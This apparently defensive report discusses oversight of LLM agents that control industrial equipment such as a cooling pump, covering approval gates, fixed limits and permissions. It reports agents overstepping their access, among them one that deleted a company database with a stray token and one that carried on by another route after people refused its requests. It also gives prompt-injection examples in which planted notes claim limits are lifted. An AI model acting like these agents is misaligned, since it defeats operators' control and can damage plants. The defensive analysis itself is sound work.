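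The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental firms couldn't see their recent bookings. Antena 3's *Dezastru în 9 secunde* reports that, two days after the incident, Crane confirmed the company had recovered the data. This is Crane's own account, and IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that others pointed out user error was still possible.

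The PocketOS incident was an IT failure, but it disrupted businesses that handle physical things. A similar failure could happen with the pump if the agent's own login can't change the pump's speed but the agent can read a file containing an engineer's token. The agent could then use the token to get around the restriction on its login.

Other cases are less certain. Adevărul's *Inteligența artificială scapă de sub control în companii* reports that the Financial Times linked two outages at Amazon's cloud division to an AI agent that accidentally deleted code, while Amazon blamed human error. Both explanations can be true if a person gave the agent more access than it needed. The same article reports that a personal agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, started deleting emails and that Yue could not stop it from a phone. An agent with access to a production server reportedly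 wiped the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

The commands that software blocked in the dry room are the closest thing to documented near misses on industrial equipment. They are on record only because Joo and Kim were running an experiment. An ordinary plant has little reason to report a command that never reached the machine.

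Attacks by people who use AI should be counted separately from failures of an operator's own agents. In January 2026 an intruder in the network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to investigate the network and help identify an industrial gateway (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). No agent belonging to the utility malfunctioned. Other attacks have destroyed equipment without any reported use of AI. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced refrigeration valves open and liquid carbon dioxide wrecked the compressors, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

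None of these cases involved a company's own AI agent damaging a machine or halting a production line. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes did not involve an AI agent either. Confirmed physical incidents involving agents therefore seem scarce, though a plant could have had one without anyone outside hearing of it.

### Why are confirmed physical cases scarce?

One possible reason is that few LLM agents can act on industrial equipment yet. The research supports this, because few published systems for buildings and factories have got beyond testing. The SANS figures suggest that AI with write access is already fairly common, but much of it may be optimisation software rather than agents.

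Effective controls could also explain the shortage. They worked in the dry room, but the Takepoint results make it hard to believe that most plants have controls that good. Still, a PLC that rejects an excessive speed will protect the pump even if nobody knows that the command came from an agent. Plants may therefore be safer than their AI governance suggests, because engineers installed protections like this long before AI arrived.

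The evidence for poor reporting is stronger, although it comes from cyberattacks. In the 2025 SANS survey, 22% of the 330 respondents had a security incident in their industrial systems during the past year, and 40% of incidents disrupted operations, which works out to about 29 disruptive incidents. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* counts 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical impacts in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 the year before. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* describes the 57 as a global total. The survey's respondents alone therefore reported about half as many incidents as were publicly recorded worldwide.

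The two counts do not measure exactly the same thing, because a disruption need not be physical and two respondents may work for the same company. But the 2026 SANS survey supports the same conclusion by a wider margin. Of its 696 respondents, 34% had an incident, and 72% of incidents caused downtime, which works out to about 170 incidents with downtime.

Some incidents are unknown even to the company where they happened. In the 2025 survey, 15% of respondents were unsure whether they had had an incident, and another 8% said company policy prevented them from answering. Only 22% actively contributed to their industry's information-sharing groups. After attackers entered a US utility in May 2025, investigators could not confirm whether the attackers had moved towards the industrial systems because there were gaps in the records of neighbouring networks, according to Help Net Security's *OT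 teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026).

Agents' mistakes are probably even harder to count. SANS asks about "security incidents", and an agent stopping a healthy pump because of a bad sensor isn't one. If an agent buys the wrong bearing, the ERP system shows only a purchasing error. Unless someone records the agent's role at the time, even a company willing to report it can't do so later.

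A lack of public cases is weak evidence that harmful events are rare. Suppose a year passes without a public case that names an agent as the cause. The expected number of such cases is then probably below 3 a year, because an average of 3 would produce an empty year only about 5% of the time. The expected number of all harmful events, public or not, is then probably below 6 a year if half of them become public with the agent named, but could be as high as 150 if only 2% do.

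The clean public record seems most likely to reflect few deployments and poor reporting, with older plant protections also preventing some harm. Deployments will grow as companies connect more agents, so a clean record from 2026 is a poor basis for trusting agents in 2028.

### How unmanaged deployments arise

A plant can acquire AI without deciding to. Food Engineering reports that makers of industrial control software are now building AI into their products. A product manager at Mitsubishi Electric Iconics expects AI assistants to build applications through the software's programming interfaces, and says such systems may eventually detect new equipment and configure themselves. If a vendor turns on a feature like this by default in a routine update, the plant gains an agent that nobody ordered or added to an inventory.

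Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, thinks embedded AI poses little risk to plants that permit only explicitly approved network connections, because it can't communicate outside its own zone. His argument works well for cloud-based AI but is less reassuring about a model that runs inside the zone, next to the PLC. TrustedSec's *We've Seen This Movie* warns about such models, which a company's main security team may be unable to see.

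Staff also bring in AI themselves. Food Engineering mentions employees who use public tools such as ChatGPT to try to improve control systems and maintenance. Suppose a technician pastes a month of a pump's vibration readings into a chatbot, is told to replace the bearing, and opens a work order. The chatbot has no write access, but its advice has changed what happens to the pump, and the maintenance system records the decision as the technician's. Industrial Cyber, a trade publication, considers AI-generated alerts and recommendations a more immediate concern than autonomous control, but a list of agents with write access would omit tools that only give advice.

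Shared accounts hide agents that have write access. An engineer who wants a quick trial may give the agent the maintenance planner's login instead of waiting for a new one. Every order the agent opens then appears under the planner's name, and nobody can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the planner too. The agent also gets the permissions that the planner has collected over the years for other jobs.

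Pilots that start well can gradually become unmanaged. The pump's agent might begin in January with permission only to read data. In March the plant lets it open work orders because its advice has been good. In May it gets permission to buy parts under €500, to save the planner time. In August, because the night shift is short of staff, someone gives it permission until September to slow the pump. Each step is reasonable, but the January risk review covered an agent that could only read, and the person who approved purchases may never have heard that it can also slow the pump.

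Asking staff which AI tools they use is therefore an unreliable way to find such agents. A better way is to list every account, token and network connection that can change a PLC, a work order or a purchase, then find out which person or program uses each one. Any that nobody can explain may belong to an agent. This search won't find the technician's chatbot, and it will be slow at the many plants that have no list of their remote connections, but it doesn't depend on anyone remembering an old pilot project.

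## Which actions need a person's approval, and does approval work?

Once the people running a plant know which agents can change something, they have to decide which changes need an approval gate, which holds an action until an authorised person allows or refuses it. Having too few gates can let one bad decision cut off a factory's cooling, but an approver who faces too many may start clicking "Approve" without reading.

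### How to sort an agent's actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the harm a wrong action could do. For an approval gate, the most important likelihood is how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong. A plant can estimate this by having the agent propose actions for a few months without carrying them out. Reversibility depends on what effects remain after someone undoes the action. An operator can restore a pump's speed in a minute, but a batch that overheated in the meantime is still spoiled.

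As a rough rule, a gate is worth having when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can, and d is the share of wrong actions the approver catches. The burden of asking for approval is c, including the approver's time, the delay and any good actions refused by mistake.

Suppose 5% of the agent's work orders are wrong, each wrong one wastes €200, and the approver catches half of them. An approval gate then saves €5 per order, which could easily be less than it costs. If 2% of the agent's stops are wrong, each wrong stop idles the factory at a cost of €100,000, and the approver again catches half, the gate saves €1,000 per stop. The formula is a poor guide when a mistake could injure someone, or when mistakes are too rare to estimate p from a trial. In those cases, whether to require approval should depend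 on impact alone.

For the pump, the result might look like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | How easily someone can undo it | Who approves if a spare pump is running | Who approves if there is no spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a work order | A wasted trip, or work on the wrong machine | Easily, until the technician starts | Nobody | Nobody |
| Buy a bearing | Wasted money, or a part that doesn't fit | Usually, until the supplier ships it | Planner, above a set price | Planner, above a set price |
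| Slow the pump | Warmer cooling water | In a minute, but heat damage remains | Nobody, within a tested range | Control-room operator |
| Stop the pump | Lost cooling | In minutes, but lost production remains | Nobody, if the spare carries the full flow | Control-room operator and shift manager |

Stopping pump CW-2 is dangerous without a spare. Even with a spare running, stopping CW-2 leaves that pump without a backup, so stopping it too needs two people's approval. A plant therefore can't give "stop" one permanent label. Ordinary software has to check the state of both pumps for each request, preferably from a flow meter rather than a maintenance schedule, which may be out of date.

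The agent should not decide which of its actions need approval. The agencies' guidance leaves that decision to system designers or operators, which makes sense because an agent that has misread the plant will probably misjudge the risk of its own plan too. If it wrongly concludes that CW-3 is running, it will treat stopping CW-2 as routine. An attacker could also mislead the agent by writing in a maintenance note that stops on CW-2 are "pre-approved".

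How a model rates risk depends on its instructions, even without an error or an attack. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an LLM judge 125 coding-agent actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. It rated 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one. An agent can reasonably ask for extra approval, but it should never be able to waive approval that the rules require.

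### Graduated schemes

Many designs give an agent more freedom for some actions than for others. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. It also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. The survey found fairly strong evidence for reading data and diagnosing faults, but much less complete evidence for making changes.

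The Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) is a proposed standard for connecting agents to laboratory instruments. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, sort an instrument's operations into four classes:

- **S0:** emergency operations, such as an emergency stop. Software always allows them.
- **S1:** routine, reversible operations without hazards. They need no approval.
- **S2:** operations that are costly, hard to reverse or use up an irreplaceable sample. They need a fresh approval or a standing permission.
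- **S3:** hazardous operations, such as those involving lasers, high voltage or robots near people. They need approval from a designated safety authority and confirmation that the interlocks are in place.

These classes don't transfer directly to the pump. LAP leaves the emergency stop unrestricted because nothing should prevent someone from halting a runaway instrument. If the same rule applied to a cooling pump without a spare, stopping the pump would be in the least restricted class, even though it is the most dangerous of the four actions. The plant's equivalent of S0 is halting the agent, which should always be possible and should leave the pump running.

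Zhu and colleagues also recognise that a laboratory might label a hazardous operation S1 to avoid approvals. They suggest that the wider community set a minimum class for each type of instrument and operation. A company with many sites could likewise set minimum classes for operating its pumps, so that a busy plant can't quietly lower the class for stopping one.

A scheme for programming PLCs ties permission to stages of work. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant with four levels:

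1. It gives advice as text.
2. It writes control code when an engineer asks for it.
3. The engineer starts a compilation, which checks whether the code is valid, and gets back any errors.
4. The engineer confirms deployment to the PLC.

Kersting and Benndorf's demonstration plant sorts coloured metal discs, and they have not yet published a quantitative evaluation. Only the last level changes what the machine does, so that is the right place for the engineer's confirmation. But successful compilation shows only that the PLC can run the code. A program that pushes the wrong disc off the belt or stops the wrong pump would also compile. Kersting and Benndorf acknowledge that checking whether the code does what it should requires hardware tests or expert review.

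The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. For the pump, a second agent might have to approve buying an expensive bearing, and both a second agent and an operator would have to approve stopping the pump. The guidance cites no test of this rule. Its value depends on how independent the agents are. If both read the same false vibration value or planted note, they are likely to agree for the same bad reason. A second agent would help more if it ran on a different model and checked other data, such as bearing temperature and motor current.

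The agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an agent gains independence in steps. The pilot that drifted from reading data in January to slowing the pump in August did this too, but the agencies' version uses continuous evaluation to determine when to expand the agent's access and when to take it back after failures.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose CW-2 vibrates at 6 millimetres per second, CW-3 is dismantled, and the agent requests approval to slow CW-2 to 1,200 revolutions per minute. A sound approval could combine LAP's token with the checks that *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes for office and software workflows.

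1. **The agent submits a request.** It cannot write to the PLC itself. Only a separate program, the executor, holds the login for that. The executor looks up the rule for slowing a pump without a spare and holds the request for the control-room operator.

2. **The operator sees what will happen.** LAP requires the actual values in readable form, the known side effects and the hazard class. For the pump, the screen might show: "Slow CW-2 from 1,500 to 1,200 rpm. Flow falls by about a fifth. No spare until Thursday. Vibration 6.0 at 08:14. Sensor replaced yesterday." As with readings in work orders, ordinary software should fill in these facts, not the agent.

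3. **The operator allows, refuses or edits the request.** If the operator changes 1,200 to 1,350, the approval has to apply to the edited value only. A refusal should cover the outcome as well as the command. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on by another approach. The pump's agent shouldn't be able to answer a refused stop by asking for a speed of zero.

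4. **Software issues a single-use token.** In LAP, this is a digitally signed record with the identity of the approver, an expiry time, a random number that works once, and a fingerprint of the approved action. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the instrument, the operation and its exact values. If the agent changes 1,200 to 900, or CW-2 to CW-4, the fingerprint no longer matches. LAP first converts the values to standard units, so 1,200 revolutions per minute and 20 per second give the same code.

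5. **The executor checks the token and the plant again.** It confirms that the signature is valid, the token is unused and in date, and the fingerprint matches. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, it also checks which version of the approval rules applied and whether the workflow really passed through the required gate. The plant has to add its own physical conditions, such as the present water temperature. If anything fails, the executor blocks the action and asks again.

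6. **The executor acts once.** It writes the setpoint, reads it back and marks the token as used. If the connection drops midway, it has to be able to try again without repeating the action. Writing 1,200 twice does no harm, but sending a purchase order twice buys two bearings.

The expiry time should depend on how quickly the facts can change. Five minutes might suit a speed change and a day might suit a purchase. The fresh check in step 5 is still needed, since someone can start work on a pump within five minutes. Similarly, the Australian guidance warns that if software checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an "allow" that is no longer valid.

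There is no evidence from a working plant for either design. LAP is a specification that nobody had implemented when Zhu and colleagues published it. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approvals from 271,035 records of code review, translation and writing assistance. Their checker also rejected artificial workflows with a missing or wrong gate. The method looks feasible, but they did not compare it with an approval system in use.

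The method also works only if the agent can't reach the login credentials. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that common coding agents typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token that had been left within its reach. Even a valid token will authorise the wrong action if the vibration sensor is wrong.

### When software loses or ignores the answer

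An approval system must carry out approved actions and block refused ones. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They followed approvals through the model that chooses an action, the framework that pauses and resumes the agent, and the workflow that connects the person's answer to an action. Most of the tests used simulated shop orders, and the rest used banking tasks and public office workflows.

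| Layer | Approved actions not completed | Refused actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 7 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| CrewAI, an agent framework | 336 of 672 | 0 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | Not counted | 4 of 59 |

Deng and colleagues gave each model 100 situations twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the shop's database instead of relying on the model's account. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. None carried out a refused action, although each model's result is compatible with a true rate of doing so of up to 3.7%.

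Most of the seven failures were repeated requests for confirmation. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order, then asked again about another the customer had already approved. In another, it confused two addresses. At least one of the extra questions was arguably justified, because it disclosed a price difference. In 3,300 further runs with approvals only, 68 approved actions remained incomplete, again about 2%.

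For the pump, this failure means that an operator approves a slowdown and walks away while the agent waits for a second confirmation and the bearing keeps wearing at full speed. On one set of tasks, repeating the exact approved action in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the improvement came from only three tasks and could be chance. Having the executor carry out the approved action directly is more dependable, with an alert if the pump's speed hasn't changed within a minute.

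The CrewAI framework recorded approvals correctly but did not always restart the approved step after pausing a workflow with parallel branches or a routing step. Repairing the way it tracked unfinished work brought completions to 672 out of 672. The 50% loss came from this particular fault, which Deng and colleagues triggered repeatedly with 42 source tasks, so it is not a general failure rate for CrewAI.

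Google's Agent Development Kit had a related fault. When two approvals arrived in one reply, it carried out only one of the two actions, in all three tasks and with every model. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately. Suppose an operator approves slowing CW-2 and speeding up CW-3 to make up the flow. If the second command is lost, the cooling water runs short even though the operator's decision was sound. A plant should treat two such commands as one action that either happens completely or not at all.

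The banking tests used a third framework, Agno, and found more dangerous faults. A customer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went through in all four cases with every model. When a customer withdrew one approved transfer and approved a different one, the old transfer went through before the framework processed the new message. In the same way, an operator who types "leave CW-2 alone, slow CW-3 instead" could end up with both pumps slowed. Withdrawing an approval should cancel its token, and a chat message alone may not do that.

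n8n is a tool for connecting business applications. Deng and colleagues replayed public n8n workflows with both an approval and a rejection, and could compare the results for 59 of them. Four carried out the action that needed approval even after a rejection. Three of these never checked the person's answer; one sent a customer reply, one queued a video and one published a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" in a status field. Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

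This failure is the worst of the three for a plant, because the only working pump stops even after an operator refuses to approve stopping it. All four workflows contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

Deng and colleagues chose situations likely to cause trouble, so their figures don't show how often such faults occur in use. But the results do show that a plant has to test each gate with both an approval and a refusal, and check the equipment afterwards. An agent that never does anything would pass a test that included only refusals. The test should also include two approvals at once, a withdrawn approval, a restart while a request is waiting, and a spare pump that fails between the approval and the action.

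### Do people catch the mistakes?

Even if the software works, the approver may not notice a bad request. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Refusing a request also takes extra effort when an approval screen has a large "Approve" button but requires a written reason for refusal.

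The most relevant test of approval screens comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. For example, a user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it had built from the raw invoices. Four groups of 20 saw different screens:

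| What the approver saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its values | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 more. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 out of 30 bad actions with each of the fuller screens.

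People also refused more good actions with the better screens, which matters more in a plant, where most requests are probably sound. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the short description, they approve five or six of the bad requests and refuse about 83 good ones. With the consequence screen, they approve two or three bad requests and refuse about 140 good ones, and the reading takes about nine hours in total instead of four and a half. The extra refusals are worth accepting for a stop that could idle the factory, but not for a €40 seal.

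Those figures may still be optimistic, because people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

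The agents may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They favour habit as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That pattern suggests habit, but better code would also need fewer comments.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, often because the user faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they had stopped reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. A run of approvals therefore isn't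 good evidence that a plant's staff trust the agent, and it is even weaker evidence that the agent deserves their trust.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed to be more serious than the general effect of time pressure would explain. AI help also appeared to offset some of the general loss of performance under time pressure, so removing the AI when an operator is hurried wouldn't necessarily be safer.

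The closest evidence from a control room is about alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a system that filtered out less important alarms. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, this group had a lower error rate than the group without the filter but set the cooling less accurately. Error rates didn't differ significantly in the two quieter scenarios. The evidence is modest because Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between these groups, but it fits the idea that cutting messages helps most when an operator already has too many.

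Turan used a simulation to explore how much fatigue could weaken approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then its catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% of actions went to the reviewer, that fell to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous requests arrived.

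An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending harmless requests before a harmful one. With a guard that forwarded most routine actions for approval, 50 such requests gave the harmful one a 40% chance of being approved. These results follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, and no real people took part. A control-room operator who gets five requests in a shift may never tire of them.

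### Is approval too routine or too slow to be useful?

The evidence largely supports the objection that approval becomes a habit. Whether approval is too slow depends on the fault. A worn bearing can wait an hour for an operator, but a seized shaft can't wait even the 33 seconds that people took with the consequence screen, so it needs an automatic trip. Approval is most difficult for faults that develop over several minutes, such as slowly overheating cooling water, because a person has time to respond but perhaps not to investigate. Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly to MCAS, which shows the danger of designing for an ideal approver.

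One response is to ask for approval less often and explain each request more. One person can easily review the two or so false alarms a day from the 200-pump plant described earlier. With the same error rate, checks every 15 seconds would raise about 11,500 false alarms a day, which would take about 106 hours to read at 33 seconds each. Better detection would help that plant more than a better approval screen.

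Zhu and colleagues recommend standing permissions with a limited scope for frequent S2 operations, so that people can concentrate on rare and hazardous ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also let software reuse an earlier approval, but only if the rules and relevant facts are the same and the approver's authority is still valid. Those facts must include everything that mattered to the decision. For example, if they omit the condition of the spare pump, CW-3, the software could reuse last week's approval to stop CW-2 while CW-3 is disassembled.

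When an agent asks for approval less often, people review fewer of its actions, so the unreviewed ones need firm limits. The plant should also check whether its approvers are still paying attention. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. A plant could also occasionally send approvers a test request they should refuse, with the connection to the pump disabled, and count how many approve it.

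An operator can also approve a bounded plan instead of each step. For the pump, the operator might allow the agent to "slow CW-2 in steps of 100 rpm, at least 15 minutes apart, to no less than 1,200 rpm, until 18:00 on Friday". The approval would lapse if the cooling water rose above 24°C. The operator would make one decision instead of three, and ordinary software can enforce every part of the plan. Approving "slow the pump as needed to protect the bearing" would also take one decision, but it would leave the agent to interpret the limits.

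The Toronto laboratory used a bounded plan, but someone could raise the plan's maximum number of injections without new approval. Any change to such a plan should therefore go through the same approval process as the original.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Well-placed intermediate checks cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. In an earlier, smaller study, participants disliked checking only at the end, and one would rather have done the task alone than check every step.

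The experiment did not compare intermediate checks with approval of every step. The method placed the checks to save time on tasks that people could redo. Nobody can redo a lost production run, so the pump's checks should come just before the actions that are hard to reverse, even if placing them elsewhere would be quicker.

A plant also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. The Australian guidance recommends that agents stop and pass the problem to a person when they are uncertain, but a careless design could confuse stopping the agent with stopping the pump. If nobody answers a request to stop pump CW-2 and there is no spare, the safe default is probably to leave it running, alert a second person after a few minutes, and rely on the automatic trip if the vibration becomes dangerous. An unanswered request to buy a bearing can go to another planner the next morning.

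Leaving things as they are is not always safe either. When the cooling water is overheating and the agent asks to start a spare pump, waiting for an answer could do more harm than a wrong approval. The plant's engineers may decide in advance that the spare should start after two minutes without an answer, provided that its valves are open and nobody is working on it. They have to set this default for each action before the agent goes live, because an operator who is too busy to answer a request won't have time to choose one. Requests should also expire, so that if the operator taps "Approve" after 40 minutes, the agent has to ask again with current readings.

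## Which limits should hold whatever the agent or the approver decides?

Agents misread data, and tired operators approve bad requests. A plant therefore also needs fixed limits. Ordinary software or hardware should enforce them, and neither the agent nor its prompt should be able to change them. Fixed limits cap the damage when the agent's judgement fails, though they don't improve that judgement.

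### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

A limit written in the prompt of the pump's agent, such as "never change the speed by more than 2% at a time", is vulnerable to prompt injection, although it is the easiest kind to add and the model will usually comply. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that a model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions. The agent may therefore treat a repair note that reads "2% limit lifted for testing" as an instruction.

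Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, compared the two approaches at the Advanced Photon Source. They gave an agent that can move motors the same safety rules either as a prompt of about 700 tokens or as five checks in the software that sends the commands: position limits, limit switches, size of move, speed and duration. They ran 50 scenarios designed to provoke dangerous moves, using four models and a simulated motor controller. Of 200 trials, 15 produced a dangerous command when the rules were in the prompt, and none did when they were coded as checks. In nine of those 15 trials, the dangerous command was a single very large move.

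The zero is unsurprising because the checks covered the dangers in the test. The 15 failures are more informative, since they came from all four models.

Small models can do much worse. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model translate operators' requests into controller commands. Even when instructed to refuse unsafe requests, the model produced commands for 7 of 35 out-of-range requests and all 10 requests that claimed approval without evidence.

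The same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the machine's state, so a filter that reads only the command's text can't tell which it is. In one of Taukoor and colleagues' examples, "Set pump speed to 45 percent" is allowed when the pump's door is locked and forbidden when it isn't. They tested four models on 15 such pairs. Given only the command and the rules, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart, because the input was identical. When also given the machine's current state, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

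An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 right, which was guaranteed because the same rules defined the correct answers. Larger models would probably do better than these four. But if software has the rule and the machine's state, there is little reason to use a language model to apply the rule.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove, and advises designers to use non-LLM safeguards to constrain what the system can do.

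### Permissions and the write route

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. The pump's agent needs to read a few measurements, open work orders, request bearings and change the speed of CW-2. It doesn't need to change CW-3's speed, the PLC's program, the alarm thresholds or the limits themselves. Alarm thresholds are easy to overlook, but an agent that can raise the vibration alarm from 5 to 9 can hide a failing bearing without sending the pump a command.

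Permissions work best when they apply to individual commands. In tests for *Device Context Protocol* (2026), five LLMs made 138 calls to reboot a lamp without permission. Software that required a separate permission for each kind of command blocked all 138, while the versions based on the Model Context Protocol allowed them all. Range checks made much less difference in these tests because the models had already corrected most out-of-range values.

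The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend limiting permissions to exact resources and times, using login credentials that expire when the job ends, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. A tool's design can also limit which equipment an agent controls. An agent can't use `set_cw2_speed(rpm)` to change the speed of CW-3, but it can use `set_pump_speed(pump, rpm)` to change the speed of any pump unless another check blocks it.

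For example, in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a key to a coating machine at Zhejiang University in China. The key has one of three levels of permission: reading the machine's state, running recipes, or manual control. The machine's own control software checks the level on every command, and a site-wide ceiling can lower it. A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the vacuum system, and the agent's workstation can read that system but not command it.

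These permissions are useless if the agent can get around them, as the one at PocketOS did. The pump's PLC should therefore accept speed changes only from the operators' panel and from one program that checks and carries out the agent's requests. A firewall should block the agent's computer from reaching the PLC. The most important limits belong in the PLC, where they apply to every command, including any that arrives by a route the plant's staff have forgotten.

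Taukoor and colleagues cite a spray-coating machine whose LLM interface changes values with no safety check between the model and the controller, although its designers noted that they could add one.

### How far and how fast the pump's speed may change

Suppose the pump normally runs at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and the plant limits the agent's reductions as follows, with all percentages taken from 1,500:

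- at most 2% (30 rpm) per step
- at least ten minutes between steps
- at most 5% (75 rpm) in any rolling hour
- at most 10% (150 rpm) in total

Now suppose a forged reading misleads the agent into slowing the pump as fast as it can:

| Minute | Largest permitted cut | New speed | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 rpm | 1,470 rpm | 2% |
| 10 | 30 rpm | 1,440 rpm | 4% |
| 20 | 15 rpm | 1,425 rpm | 5% |
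| 60 | 30 rpm | 1,395 rpm | 7% |
| 70 | 30 rpm | 1,365 rpm | 9% |
| 80 | 15 rpm | 1,350 rpm | 10% |

The agent can't cut more than 5% before minute 60. The remaining 5% takes at least three steps, so the agent can't finish before minute 80. Without the hourly limit, it would need only 40 minutes.

Someone would have those 80 minutes to detect the problem. An independent electricity meter would help, because after 20 minutes the pump would already be drawing about 14% less power than usual.

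The total limit probably protects the plant more than the step limits do. At 1,350 rpm the flow is about 10% lower, so water that used to warm by 5°C warms by about 5.6°C instead. If the plant has tested that speed and found it harmless, a misled agent can't overheat the machines by slowing the pump, even if nobody notices for a month. The step limits matter more when the agent needs a wide range to be useful.

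These limits would also block the slowdown to 1,200 rpm in the earlier examples, even if an operator approved the agent's request. An operator who wanted that speed would have to set it at the control panel.

The software should measure the total change from the pump's normal speed of 1,500, not from each morning's speed. Otherwise, a misled agent could cut the speed by 10% every day and have the pump at 48% of its normal speed after a week. MCAS had a similar flaw because it reset after each correction by the pilot. Restarting the software must not clear the total either. The limit should apply to the pump, not to each agent, or two agents could each use the full 10%.

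### Locks and interlocks

Two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example if the agent slows CW-2 just as a technician stops CW-3. A software lock prevents this by giving one person or program exclusive control of the equipment for a limited time.

At the Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues require agents to have exclusive control before they move equipment, limit how often agents can send commands, and let an operator override them immediately. Some of the accelerator's software also marks hardware that another process is changing, which stops new automated procedures from starting. An agent working on the pump should lock the whole cooling loop, because CW-2 and CW-3 back each other up. The lock should expire in case the agent crashes while holding it. A technician reaching inside the pump also needs a padlock on the power switch, because no software command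 can open it.

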